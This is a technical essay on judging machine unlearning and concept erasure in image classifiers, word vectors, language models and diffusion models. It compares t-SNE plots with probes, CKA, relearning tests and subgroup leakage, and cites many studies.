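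- SSD (selective synaptic dampening) shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the training data as a whole.
- POUR-P removes part of the last activation before the classifier by projection and leaves the earlier layers alone.
- POUR-D is a version of POUR that trains the network instead.

Most of them worked, judging by the models' outputs. Only Boundary Shrink still predicted the forgotten class with any frequency (13.6% of the time), and five of the seven kept their accuracy on the other classes within 1.5 percentage points of the original model's. The results from the activations are more mixed. In this table, CKA is the average similarity to the retrained models on images of the forgotten class.

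| Model | Forgotten class in the t-SNE plot | Accuracy on other classes | Probe accuracy on forgotten class | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Distinct cluster | 98.4% | 98.2% | 0.580 |
| Retrained | Diffuse | 98.7% | 45.1% | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | Diffuse | 99.0% | 46.0% | 0.517 |
| Boundary Shrink | Diffuse, other classes distorted | 84.3% | 49.4% | 0.443 |
| UNSIR | Diffuse, other classes distorted | 27.6% | 54.2% | 0.017 |
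| SSD | Distinct cluster | 97.4% | 70.2% | 0.603 |
| POUR-D | Distinct cluster | 96.9% | 70.2% | 0.630 |
| Amnesiac | Distinct cluster | 97.9% | 74.7% | 0.087 |
| POUR-P | Distinct cluster | 98.4% | 83.4% | 0.627 |

The plot and the probe agree. The probe recovers the forgotten class at least 70% of the time where the class forms a distinct cluster in the plot, and at most 54% of the time where it looks diffuse. This makes sense because both test whether the forgotten images stand apart from the rest.

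CKA ranks the methods differently. SCRUB looks closest to retraining in the plot and on the probe, but its CKA is lower than the original model's. By this measure, unlearning with SCRUB made the activations less like a retrained model's. POUR-P has the highest probe accuracy of the seven methods, so it looks worst on that test, but its CKA is the second best.

These results are consistent. The CKA scores in the table compare only images of the forgotten class, so they measure how the airplanes are arranged relative to one another, not whether they are separate from ships and birds. After Amnesiac, the airplanes are still separate from the other classes, but their arrangement has almost nothing in common with the one in retrained models. A t-SNE plot that colours every airplane red can't show this difference in arrangement, because the reader can't tell which airplane is which.

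Low scores can also mislead when a paper treats lower as better. A membership inference attack tries to tell from a model's outputs whether an image was in its training data. On the forget set, the attack scored 81.1% for the original model, 26.3% for the held-out retrained model, 4.2% for Amnesiac and 4.9% for SSD. The scores for Amnesiac and SSD are far below the retrained model's, so they don't show that either method matches retraining.

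### Movement that the plot leaves out

The study also measured how far each method moved the average activation, and in which direction, compared with retraining. On forgotten images, SCRUB moved it in almost the same direction as retraining, with a cosine of 0.925, compared with 0.956 for the held-out retrained model. On retained images, SCRUB's cosine was −0.280, compared with 0.543 for the held-out model. SCRUB, Boundary Shrink and SSD all moved the average for retained images partly in the direction opposite to retraining.

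SCRUB also moved the retained average 4.6 times as far as retraining did, in a comparison with a single retrained model. That may still be a short distance, since retraining needn't move retained images much. But a separate t-SNE map of SCRUB's activations would not show even a long shift, because moving all the points together leaves the distances between them unchanged. The neat retained clusters in SCRUB's panel are therefore compatible with either a short or a long shift.

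The researchers resampled the ten retrained models 10,000 times to test whether such differences exceed the normal variation between training runs. They counted a method as inconsistent with retraining on a given measure if its score fell outside the range for pairs of retrained models in at least 95% of the resamples. The six measures were CKA and direction, each on the forgotten and the retained images, and CKA on two parts of the forgotten images' activations: the part along the direction in which retraining moves them, and the remainder. Six methods were inconsistent with retraining on all six measures. POUR-P was inconsistent on four and undecided on the two that concern retained images.

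The results of these comparisons depend on the layer. In the first three of the four layers examined, even the original model had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained one. A plot of one of those layers could therefore show an edited model matching a retrained one even if the edit had done nothing. The probe results in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* follow the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, probes on an early layer were 67.6% accurate for the retrained model and 67.8% accurate for one that had only continued training on retained images. Just before the classifier, probe accuracy was 83.3% and 90.2%, respectively.

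Activations can also differ from a retrained model's without any effect on the outputs. *Erased, but Not Gone* proves this with a simple construction. ResNet-18's last activation has 512 numbers, and with ten classes, the final layer computes only ten weighted sums of them. There are therefore at least 502 independent directions in which the activation can change without changing the outputs. Adding a long enough vector along one of these directions to every forgotten image's activation would produce a new island in a PCA plot. The island would reflect a real difference from retraining, but the outputs would stay the same.

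### Scatter caused by damage

The forgotten class scatters after Boundary Shrink and UNSIR, much as it does after retraining, but the retained classes also lose their shape. On retained images, CKA with the retrained models was 0.750 for Boundary Shrink and 0.044 for UNSIR, compared with 0.926 for the held-out retrained model.

The damage spreads because classes share features. The early layers of an image classifier detect edges, colours and textures that every class depends on. CKA dropped in these layers after Boundary Shrink and UNSIR but stayed high after the other methods the study checked. Editing these shared features can't affect airplanes alone. The network gets worse at grouping images of every class, so the other classes scatter along with the airplanes.

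The probe's accuracy on the forgotten class doesn't show this alone. After UNSIR it was 54.2%, not far from the retrained model's 45.1%. But the probe classified only 23.9% of retained images correctly, compared with 98.3% for the retrained model. It probably gave the forgotten class's label to many images of other classes, which would inflate the 54.2%.

An experiment in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* shows how damage can pass for success. Boundary Unlearning, the family of methods to which Boundary Shrink belongs, ran for between 1 and 20 passes through the CIFAR-10 data:

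| Passes | Probe accuracy above the retrained model's | Accuracy on retained classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 points | 79.2% |
| 5 | 2.9 points | 43.3% |
| 10 | 2.0 points | 32.7% |
| 20 | 0.6 points | 21.8% |

After 20 passes, the edited model is close to useless, even though its probe results nearly match those of the retrained model, which classifies 89.7% of the retained images correctly. Readers of a before-and-after figure should therefore look at the retained classes first. If those have lost their shape, the scatter of the forgotten class is weak evidence of forgetting.

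A figure also shows a particular run of a method, and runs differ a great deal. Three studies applied SSD to ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10:

| Study | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Accuracy on the other classes | Reference for the other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Erased, but Not Gone* | 0% | 97.4% | 98.4% in the original model |
| *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* | 88.2% | 89.6% | 89.7% in a retrained model |
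| Hatami and colleagues | 0% | 65.1% | 84.8% in the original model |

SSD worked well in one study, caused almost no forgetting in another and did serious damage in a third. The studies used different settings, and the second split the network between two parties. SCRUB's results also varied with the setting. With the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the model still identified the forgotten class 67.8% of the time after SCRUB, so the promising CIFAR-10 plot doesn't show how SCRUB behaves elsewhere.

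### How fast the models relearned

If a distinct cluster meant that a model had kept an ability in usable form, models with such clusters should relearn it quickly. *Erased, but Not Gone* reports its relearning test, with five images and a threshold of 90%, for four of the methods:

| Model | Forgotten class in the plot | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
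|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | Diffuse | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | Distinct cluster | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | Distinct cluster | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| Amnesiac | Distinct cluster | 0 of 3 | Not reached | Not applicable |
| SCRUB | Diffuse | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |

SSD and POUR-D fit the prediction. They relearned the class in fewer passes than any retrained model and with less harm to the other classes, which is good evidence that they had kept something from the original training. Amnesiac had a distinct cluster, and a probe recovered the class 74.7% of the time, but contrary to the prediction, the model never reached 90% when relearning it. Information that a new classifier can read from the activations can apparently be hard for the model to recover, at least with this training recipe.

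SCRUB relearned airplanes fastest, despite having the plot most like the retrained model's. But it did so by losing every other class, so its speed is weak evidence that it had retained information about airplanes. Three runs per method are too few to establish how well plots predict relearning, but Amnesiac's result shows that a distinct cluster doesn't guarantee fast relearning.

### A cluster like the retrained model's

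*Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* concerns vertical federated learning, in which several organisations hold different data about the same people or objects. Each computes activations from its own data and sends them to a party that holds the labels. Because the activations leave the organisation that computed them, what they reveal matters even if the final classifier never predicts the forgotten class.

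One of the study's t-SNE figures plots chest X-rays from a COVID-19 dataset. The forgotten class forms a clear cluster in the retrained model and an almost identical one after Boundary Unlearning. The caption describes this as "visually confirming the forgetting illusion", meaning that the model only appears to have forgotten the class.

If the edited model's cluster looks like the retrained model's, the plot alone suggests that unlearning succeeded. The evidence against Boundary Unlearning comes from the measurements, not the plot. A linear probe identified the forgotten class 94.7% of the time, about 15 percentage points more often than with the retrained model. In a separate comparison that used a small neural network as the probe, the gap was about 12 points.

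The study also measured separation directly, with the score

F = ‖μᵤ − μᵣ‖² / (Vᵤ + Vᵣ),

where μᵤ and μᵣ are the average activations of forgotten and retained images, and Vᵤ and Vᵣ are the total variances of the two groups. F was 0.031 for the retrained model and 0.115 after Boundary Unlearning, nearly four times as high. Since t-SNE is a poor guide to how far apart groups are, two panels can look alike despite such a difference.

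Similarity to the original model would have been little help in judging forgetting. The retrained model had a CKA of 0.981 with the original, and Boundary Unlearning had 0.957, so a reader who took high similarity as a sign of failed forgetting would have judged the retrained model the worse of the two.

In the same figure, a method labelled Target scatters all the points. The resulting model classified only 34.3% of the retained X-rays correctly, against 92.8% for the retrained model, which the study rightly describes as collapse. Its probe accuracy was also about nine percentage points below the retrained model's, which on its own could be mistaken for unusually thorough forgetting.

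### Forgotten images that leave their class

When the forget set contains only some images from each class, a retrained model still learns the classes from the remaining images, so the forgotten images should mostly stay near others of their class. Yu and colleagues apply this standard in the t-SNE figure where they accuse a competing method, SalUn, of "severe over-forgetting".

That figure comes from an experiment that removed 20% of CIFAR-100's training images, with the most affected class losing about three times as many as the least affected. The forgotten images stay close to their classes after retraining and after FaLW, the method the paper proposes, but not after SalUn. SalUn selects the weights with the most influence on the forget set and, in the usual version, trains those weights with random labels for the forgotten images, which plausibly drives the images out of their classes.

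It is harder to say whether the effect is severe. The paper defines over-forgetting as giving an image's true class a clearly lower probability than a retrained model would, and distance in a t-SNE plot doesn't measure that. With 30% of the images removed and the same imbalance between classes, the retrained model classified 57.1% of the forgotten images correctly, SalUn 55.2% and FaLW 57.7%. FaLW is closer to the retrained model, but SalUn is only about two points below it. An average can hide larger errors in opposite directions, and the paper finds that SalUn's errors vary between classes. Still, a reader who saw only the plot would expect a much bigger difference.

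The figure also has no panel for the original model. That model trained on all the images, so it would presumably keep the forgotten ones inside their classes too. Points that stay inside their classes are therefore consistent with both faithful unlearning and no unlearning. The accuracies show that FaLW did unlearn something, since a model that had forgotten nothing would classify nearly all of those images correctly.

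A probe may not resolve the question either. In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, when the forget set was a random 5% or 10% of the images, linear probes did no better than guessing at telling forgotten from retained images, both for the retrained model and for every unlearning method tested. One possible reason is that unfamiliar images lie farther from the centre of their class in all directions, which no flat boundary can detect. Whatever the reason, a reader should expect mixed colours in such a plot whether or not the method worked.

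The vision transformer benchmark, by contrast, treats it as a good sign when forgotten images move away from the core of their classes in its PCA plot. Some movement may well be right, because a retrained model is less sure of images it hasn't seen, but too much would be the over-forgetting that Yu and colleagues describe. The direction of movement doesn't show which has happened, so the figure needs a standard for how far the forgotten images should move.

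FaLW compares each forgotten image with images of the same class that the model has never seen, which requires no retraining. Suppose the model gives unseen frog images an average probability of 0.55 of being frogs, with a standard deviation of 0.20. A forgotten frog image at 0.30 is 1.25 standard deviations below the average, so FaLW reduces the pressure to forget it further. A plot could include a similar comparison by showing unseen images in a third colour. If unlearning worked, the forgotten images should be spread around their class in much the same way as the unseen ones.

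Comparing forgotten examples with unseen examples of the same class works only if the forget set doesn't include the whole class. When a method is used to unlearn every frog in the training data, it also changes how the model represents frogs it has never seen, so those frogs no longer provide an independent standard.

### Dispersion read as success

Pathak and Das read the scattering of airplanes in their t-SNE plot as a sign that their projection method works. The method smooths each airplane activation with those of its nearest neighbours, then averages the results to get a direction that represents the class. It then trains the last part of the network so that airplane activations have almost no component along that direction, while the other classes stay recognisable.

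Accuracy on the forgotten class, "airplane", fell to about 0.2%. The goal was random guessing, which would still label one airplane image in ten correctly, so this model is avoiding the label instead of guessing.

They support the plot with a silhouette score that fell from 0.301 to 0.246. This score is an average over all ten classes, and they attribute the fall mainly to airplanes. If airplanes are a tenth of the images and nothing else changed, the airplanes' average score would have to fall by 0.55, for example from 0.30 to −0.25. That could have happened, but the retained classes may also have become less compact. Separate scores for the airplanes and the other classes would show how much each contributed to the fall.

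The distances between class centres don't straightforwardly support the claim that the classes mixed. After the edit, the airplane centre was farther from the centres of most other classes, including 24.2% farther from the ship centre. Greater distance usually makes classes easier to tell apart, unless the spread within them grows even more.

Their strongest evidence is a linear probe, trained after the edit, which recovered airplanes 10.2% of the time, compared with 95.1% before. They conclude that the projection "irreversibly destroys" the linear information about the class. But showing that the loss is irreversible would require a relearning test, and a linear probe cannot rule out that nonlinear information remains.

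The paper describes the airplanes after the edit as a "partially dispersed halo", not as points spread evenly among the other classes. Any remaining grouping suggests that the activations still distinguish some airplanes from other images.

Removing a class's main direction need not make the class unrecognisable. According to the paper, an airplane's activation lies almost entirely along the removed direction, so projection leaves almost nothing of it. If that were exactly true, every airplane would end up close to zero. A classifier could then identify airplanes by the length of the activation alone, and they would form the tightest cluster in the plot. The figure does not show the airplanes collapsing in this way.

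A probe accuracy of 10% is also far below what *Erased, but Not Gone* reports for a retrained model with the same class, network and dataset. The two studies trained their probes separately, but the gap suggests that the projection removed more than retraining would have. The result meets Pathak and Das's own standard for success, but if the goal is to match a retrained model, the projection probably removed too much.

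### Reference points within the figure

Hatami and colleagues' t-SNE figure shows four retained CIFAR-10 classes, the forgotten class (frogs) and a class the network never learned (trucks). The trucks are a useful reference point because, if the network has forgotten frogs, it should represent frogs much as it represents trucks. If a forgotten class stands out far more than a novel one, the claim of unlearning deserves suspicion, even if the paper includes no retrained model for comparison.

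The paper acknowledges that the comparison is rough. The network has already learned edges and textures from frogs, but a novel class may contain patterns it has never encountered. Trucks also differ from frogs in how closely they resemble the retained animals and ships. Repeating the comparison with several novel classes would show how much the result depends on the choice of trucks.

The other reference is logit masking, which prevents the classifier from choosing the forgotten class but leaves the weights unchanged. Its activations are therefore identical to the original model's, and its panel should be too if t-SNE runs with the same settings and seed. Any visible difference between the two panels comes from the projection and indicates how much of the variation elsewhere in the figure readers can ignore.

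Logit masking also shows how little can be learned from outputs about changes inside a model. With a small five-layer network on CIFAR-10, it gave 90.9% accuracy on retained classes and 0% on forgotten ones. Retraining gave nearly the same result, 90.7% and 0%, but masking had changed no activations.

Hatami and colleagues base their main argument on tables of the dissimilarity between activations in the full space, from which they subtract the retrained model's table. Entries near zero mean that the edited model keeps classes about as far apart as the retrained one does. They also compute a selectivity score for each layer:

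selectivity = fall in how well a probe separates forgotten from retained images − fall in a probe's accuracy on retained classes.

If the first falls by 30 points and the second by 5, selectivity is 25 points. An edit that damages everything equally scores about zero, so a low score would flag methods like UNSIR. The score to aim for is the retrained model's, rather than the highest possible, because retraining leaves some separation in place. A method with twice the retrained model's selectivity has removed more than retraining does.

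### Language models

All of this is harder with language models, because retraining one from scratch usually takes too much compute. *Erased, but Not Gone* suggests a partial solution for information that a model acquired in fine-tuning. The researcher takes the model from before fine-tuning and fine-tunes it again without the examples to be forgotten. This produces a true retrained reference for that stage with far less compute than full retraining. The method doesn't help with text from the original training data. For a broad concept, such as knowledge of a subject, there may be no definite set of examples to leave out.

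Comparison with a retrained model matters at least as much for text as for images, because a retrained model may hardly separate the forgotten class. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* includes a small network that sorts questions from Yahoo Answers by topic. A probe picked out the forgotten topic 53.6% of the time in the retrained model, little better than guessing, and 60.7% after Boundary Unlearning. The higher score suggests that the edit left some information about the topic in the network, even though 60.7% would have been well below the retrained model's score in the X-ray experiment.

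Lin and colleagues' plot of a large language model's activations has no reference for comparison, and their other main test looks at the model's outputs, so neither shows whether the original answers can still be recovered. Editing an unrelated set of facts in the same way would at least show how much of the movement in the plot comes from the editing itself.

The study of multilingual unlearning also computes distances in the full activation space, which avoids the distortion in its PCA plots. But a distance, like a gap in a plot, measures only how far the activations moved. A researcher would need a probe or a relearning test to find out whether the model still holds the answer.

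## Judging a plot offered as evidence of concept erasure

Concept erasure aims to make a probe do no better than guessing, not to match a retrained model, so readers can check an erasure plot against the paper's own probe results. Two early papers on gender in word vectors used t-SNE plots, one to argue that the gender information was still there and the other to argue that it was gone.

### A plot that showed what was left

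A word vector is a fixed list of numbers that represents a word, learned from the words that occur near it in text. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested two methods for removing gender bias from such vectors. Both methods defined a word's bias as its position along the direction from "she" to "he". The first (Bolukbasi et al., 2016) sets that position to zero for every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother". The second (Zhao et al., 2018) trains new vectors so that gender information collects in the last number, which users can drop. Both methods worked well when judged by the "she" to "he" direction.

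Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors, excluding words gendered by definition. They split the debiased vectors into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres. The clusters still matched the original bias for 92.5% of words with the first debiasing method and 85.6% with the second, compared with 99.9% and 100% before debiasing. Their t-SNE plots show the same two groups.

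The groups remained because debiasing had hardly changed how similar most words were to each other. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

This is a sound use of a plot, because the visible groups are evidence that the vectors still reflect gender. Gonen and Goldberg measured separately how well a classifier could recover it. They trained a kernel classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000:

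| Debiasing method | Clusters match gender | Classifier predicts gender |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the "she" to "he" direction | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| Collect gender in the last number and drop it | 85.6% | 96.5% |

The two tests rank the methods in opposite orders, perhaps partly because they used different sets of words. Still, a reader who chose the method with the less tidy clusters would have chosen the one from which gender was easier to predict.

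### A plot that showed mixing

A year later, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection, which assumes that gender affects the vectors along many directions and learns those directions from data:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender. It scores each vector x by w·x, where w is a direction of length 1.
2. Replace each x with x − (w·x)w. Every vector now has a score of zero, so this classifier is useless.
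3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

The method is named after a classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that the classifier scores as zero. Each round removes one direction if the attribute has two values.

They ran 35 rounds on word vectors for 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words. Their t-SNE figure shows the 2,000 most male-biased and 2,000 most female-biased words at the start and after 3, 18 and 35 rounds. The male-biased and female-biased words start as two clear groups and gradually merge into one mixed cloud.

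Unlike most such papers, theirs also measures how mixed the points are by gender, both in the plot and in the full space. They split the points into two clusters with k-means and computed the V-measure, which is 0 if the clusters are unrelated to gender and 100% if they match it exactly.

| Test | Before | After 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| V-measure in the t-SNE plot | 83.88% | 0.44% |
| V-measure in the full space | 100% | 0.31% |
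| Accuracy of a linear classifier | 100% | 49.3% |
| Accuracy of a small neural network | Not reported | 85.0% |

If the two clusters are equally large, a V-measure of 0.31% means that they match gender for about 53% of the words. The mixing was therefore real and not an artifact of t-SNE. Yet the neural network recovered gender for 85.0% of the words. Even a perfectly accurate plot could have shown the same mixed cloud, because groups can overlap almost completely in the full space and still differ in ways that a nonlinear classifier can use.

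The choice of nonlinear classifier also mattered. A kernel classifier of the type Gonen and Goldberg had used performed at chance on these vectors. If Ravfogel and colleagues had repeated only the earlier paper's clustering and classification tests, erasure would have looked complete.

They did repeat a test of neighbours, which detected more of the bias than clustering did. For each profession on a list, they counted how many of its 100 nearest words had originally been biased towards one gender. This count had a correlation of 0.852 with the profession's own original bias before the projection, and 0.734 afterwards. Splitting all the words into two clusters can't detect many small groups of words that each lean towards one gender. Some of the remaining correlation may be harmless, since "chemist" will be near other scientific words whether or not those words used to lean male.

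A t-SNE plot can mix classes that a hyperplane separates, so the paper is wrong to say that its t-SNE results "clearly demonstrate that the classes are no longer linearly separable". The evidence that the classes are no longer linearly separable is the linear classifier's accuracy of 49.3%.

Loss of perfect separability would also be weak evidence of erasure by itself. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) explains that the first projection already makes perfect separation impossible. A new linear classifier may still get almost every word right afterwards.

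### One projection instead of many

Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that one projection could replace the series used in iterative nullspace projection. They computed the average vector for each gender and removed the direction from one average to the other. After this step, a linear classifier predicted gender correctly 50.6% of the time. The iterative method needed 14 rounds to reach 50.5%.

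The 35 rounds of the older method don't seem to have removed more gender information than the single projection. A small neural network recovered gender 81.6% of the time after the single projection, slightly less often than after the 35 rounds. But the 35 rounds did change other things, replacing 43 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words (three per word), compared with 8 for the single projection.

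As a side effect, the 35 rounds raised the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues instead followed their single projection with 34 projections along random directions, the correlation reached 0.478 on average. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing dimensions, whatever they represented, and is little evidence that the later rounds removed subtle traces of gender that had distorted the similarities.

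The same could happen in a before-and-after plot. If an erasure method removes 35 directions, some of the rearrangement in the second panel will be unrelated to gender. A third panel, made after removing 35 random directions, would show how much of it is.

### What equal averages guarantee

A proof in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows why a single projection is enough to guard an attribute linearly. Ravfogel and colleagues had defined guarding by accuracy, but *LEACE* defines an attribute as linearly guarded if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function (the kind that logistic regression minimises). This is true exactly when every class has the same average activation.

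One direction of the proof starts from the fact that a linear predictor's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average activation. With a convex loss, replacing the individual scores in a class with their average can't increase the expected loss. If all the classes have the same average activation, this replacement gives every input the same score, so a constant guess does at least as well as the linear predictor.

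Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared change. For two classes, its formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · (δᵀC⁻¹(x − m)) / (δᵀC⁻¹δ),

where δ is the difference between the class averages, m is the overall average and C is the covariance matrix, which must be invertible for this version. Like the single projection of Haghighatkhah and colleagues, LEACE moves every activation along δ. It differs in how far it moves each one, because it takes into account how the activations vary in other directions.

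The guarantee is about loss rather than accuracy, so a linear classifier may still be right more often than chance. Suppose four red points have the values 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four blue points have the values −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both colours average zero, so logistic regression gives every point a 50% chance of being red. But a classifier that labels positive values red and negative values blue gets six of the eight points right.

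LEACE gives the two classes equal averages, and PCA's coordinates are weighted sums of the original numbers, so after erasure the two colours have exactly the same centre in a PCA plot of the data used to fit LEACE. Any gap between their centres must therefore disappear, and the panel made after erasure adds no evidence about what a nonlinear probe could find. A t-SNE plot can be more informative because it can separate classes that have equal averages. If the colours still form groups in it after linear erasure, that is evidence that nonlinear information remains.

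*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of this information LEACE leaves. It uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling, and activations from four image models. The table gives the AUC for predicting an erased attribute, averaged over 85 pairs of attributes. Ranges cover the four models.

| Probe | AUC after LEACE |
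|---|---|
| Linear, on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, on new photographs | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, on new photographs | 0.863–0.903 |

The first result follows from the theorem and would be the same for any dataset, so a paper that reports only this result has not tested its erasure. The second is slightly above chance because averages that are equal in one sample are only roughly equal in another.

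### Erasure that targets nonlinear probes

Newer methods are designed to defeat nonlinear probes as well. Saillenfest and Lemberger learn a projection that makes the whole distribution of activations, not just its average, as similar as possible between genders. Their best version applies a form of LEACE first, because matching the distributions alone tends to leave some linear information behind.

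They tested it on word vectors much like those of Ravfogel and colleagues, and their t-SNE figure also shows the genders mixing. A neural network predicted gender correctly 51.8% of the time after their method, compared with 85.0% after iterative nullspace projection. Readers couldn't see this difference in the two figures, since the genders mix in both.

The 51.8% accuracy comes from a projection that keeps 125 dimensions, while the plot shows one that keeps 150. Gender was generally easier to recover from projections that kept more dimensions, so the probe would probably score slightly higher on the plotted vectors. A caption should give the probe's accuracy on the same vectors that the figure shows.

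Strong erasure can also remove information that researchers want to keep. Simai and colleagues address this with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses each activation and then reconstructs it. The second network receives the person's gender along with the compressed version, so the compressed version doesn't need to contain it. A penalty on statistical dependence discourages it from doing so. Both studies used BERT's vectors for biographies:

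| Vectors | Gender predicted | Occupation predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Simai and colleagues | About 56% | About 74% |

A plot coloured by gender might look equally mixed for all three edits, although they differ by 20 percentage points in how well they preserve occupation. Colouring the same points by occupation could reveal some of that loss.

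Simai and colleagues describe 56% accuracy as approximately chance. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's data, guessing was right 53.5% of the time. Their result of 55.9%, on a test set of about 100,000 biographies, is about 15 standard errors above that. The erasure is strong, but some information about gender remains.

Some gender information has to remain for the vectors to predict occupation well. Women and men tend to have different occupations, so anything that reveals a person's occupation gives a clue to their gender. Simai and colleagues prove that their method can remove an attribute completely and keep everything else, but the proof assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else. They acknowledge that this assumption is idealized and that training may not reach the perfect reconstruction and independence that the proof also requires.

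Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, ran one of the broadest tests so far, covering 13 language models and three attributes: gender, safety, and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user). Their method trains a neural network to predict the attribute, then moves each activation in a direction that makes the prediction harder. To avoid damaging other information, it moves activations only in directions in which similar, unedited activations vary. After every eight rounds of editing, it trains a new network to detect any remaining information about the attribute.

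They then trained another network to test the result. After LEACE alone, this network was about 19 percentage points more accurate than guessing the most common label, on average over the 39 combinations of model and attribute. After the strongest version of their method, the average distance from that baseline was 0.1 points. This second average covers the 37 combinations in which accuracy on a second property, such as occupation, fell by no more than three points.

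The 0.1 is probably somewhat optimistic. The method produces a series of edits, and for each combination the paper reports the one that scored closest to chance on the test set. Choosing the edit on one set of inputs and reporting its score on another would avoid this bias.

The main results also rely on a single type of probe, a small neural network, the same type the method trains against. Avitan and colleagues describe their results as measurements under a fixed protocol, not as a guarantee that nobody could recover the attribute. Simai and colleagues include additional probes and a permutation test for dependence.

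### Attributes that remain visible within subgroups

Ravfogel and colleagues warned that gender might remain recoverable within a single occupation, so in each round of their work on biographies they trained the classifier on people from one randomly chosen occupation. One of their t-SNE figures shows only professors, which checks for this kind of leakage better than a plot of everyone.

He and colleagues found such leakage in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. Suppose the hospital wants to share activations so that others can learn to detect a collapsed lung, without revealing which patients have a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. The two are closely linked. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube, compared with 11% of those without.

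After LEACE, an attacker could still tell which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube, with an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. Two common checks did not reveal this. A linear probe on the data used to fit LEACE had an AUC of exactly 0.5. The best attack on new images had an AUC of 0.804, which is far from chance but below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, so the activations seemed to reveal nothing about tubes beyond what the diagnosis already did.

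Some leakage of this kind is unavoidable if the activations are to remain useful to a linear classifier. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for images with a collapsed lung and 0 for the others, whether or not there is a tube. Then it averages 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for those without, so it contains information about tubes. LEACE has to make these two averages equal. To still separate the diagnoses equally well, the score must average 0.77 lower for images with a tube than for images without one that have the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can therefore use the score to detect the tube.

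The shift also made the activations less useful. Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated with a tube became harder to detect than untreated ones, and a linear probe's AUC for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that makes the averages equal within each diagnosis instead. It raised the AUC for collapsed lungs to 0.865, but it did little against nonlinear attacks, and the AUC for detecting tubes within a diagnosis was 0.767, almost the same as before. With another method, which other researchers had proposed for medical images, a neural network detected tubes within a diagnosis more accurately after erasure than before it.

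Leakage within subgroups seems to matter mainly when the attribute is closely linked to something the activations must preserve. On the CelebA photographs, where most pairs of attributes were weakly linked, the AUC for the whole dataset was on average within about 0.003 of the AUC within subgroups. The X-ray result also depends on a small group, because each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung.

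A plot of all the X-rays, coloured by tube, could look well mixed even if the colours separated within each diagnosis. The figure should therefore have one panel for each diagnosis, and the paper should report probe results for the same groups. Average accuracy can also hide losses that erasure causes in some subgroups. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, separated the unwanted attribute from task information before applying existing erasure methods. At similar levels of leakage, this raised accuracy for the worst-performing subgroup by an average of 21.89 percentage points.

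### Erasing a subject from an image generator

After erasing a concept such as "dog" from an image generator, researchers usually test the result by asking for the subject by name. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that the model may fail to draw a dog either because it has lost the ability or because the word "dog" no longer leads it to draw one.

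To distinguish them, the researchers tried other ways of getting the edited model to produce a dog. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by the prompt. They ran the original model for 5 or 10 of its 50 steps, then had the edited model finish the picture. In another test, they searched for a numerical prompt that would bring the subject back. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased subject, averaged over ten kinds of object and three artistic styles, for four of the methods they tested.

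| Method | Name in prompt | Optimised prompt | Picture after 5 steps | Picture after 10 steps | Unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All four methods pass the usual test. UCE edits the layers through which the prompt guides the picture, and the subject returned in most pictures once the model had another way to produce it. STEREO resisted the optimised prompts but drew the subject in about a fifth of the pictures that the original model had started. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the subject less likely, removed the subject most thoroughly but was much worse than UCE at drawing unrelated subjects.

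The unfinished pictures are imperfect evidence of leftover knowledge, because they may already contain the outline of a dog. The original model produced a recognisable subject 78.0% of the time, which provides an upper reference. A model trained without any pictures of dogs would provide a lower one, but the study doesn't include one. The results for optimised prompts are less affected by this problem, because the model starts from noise rather than from an unfinished picture.

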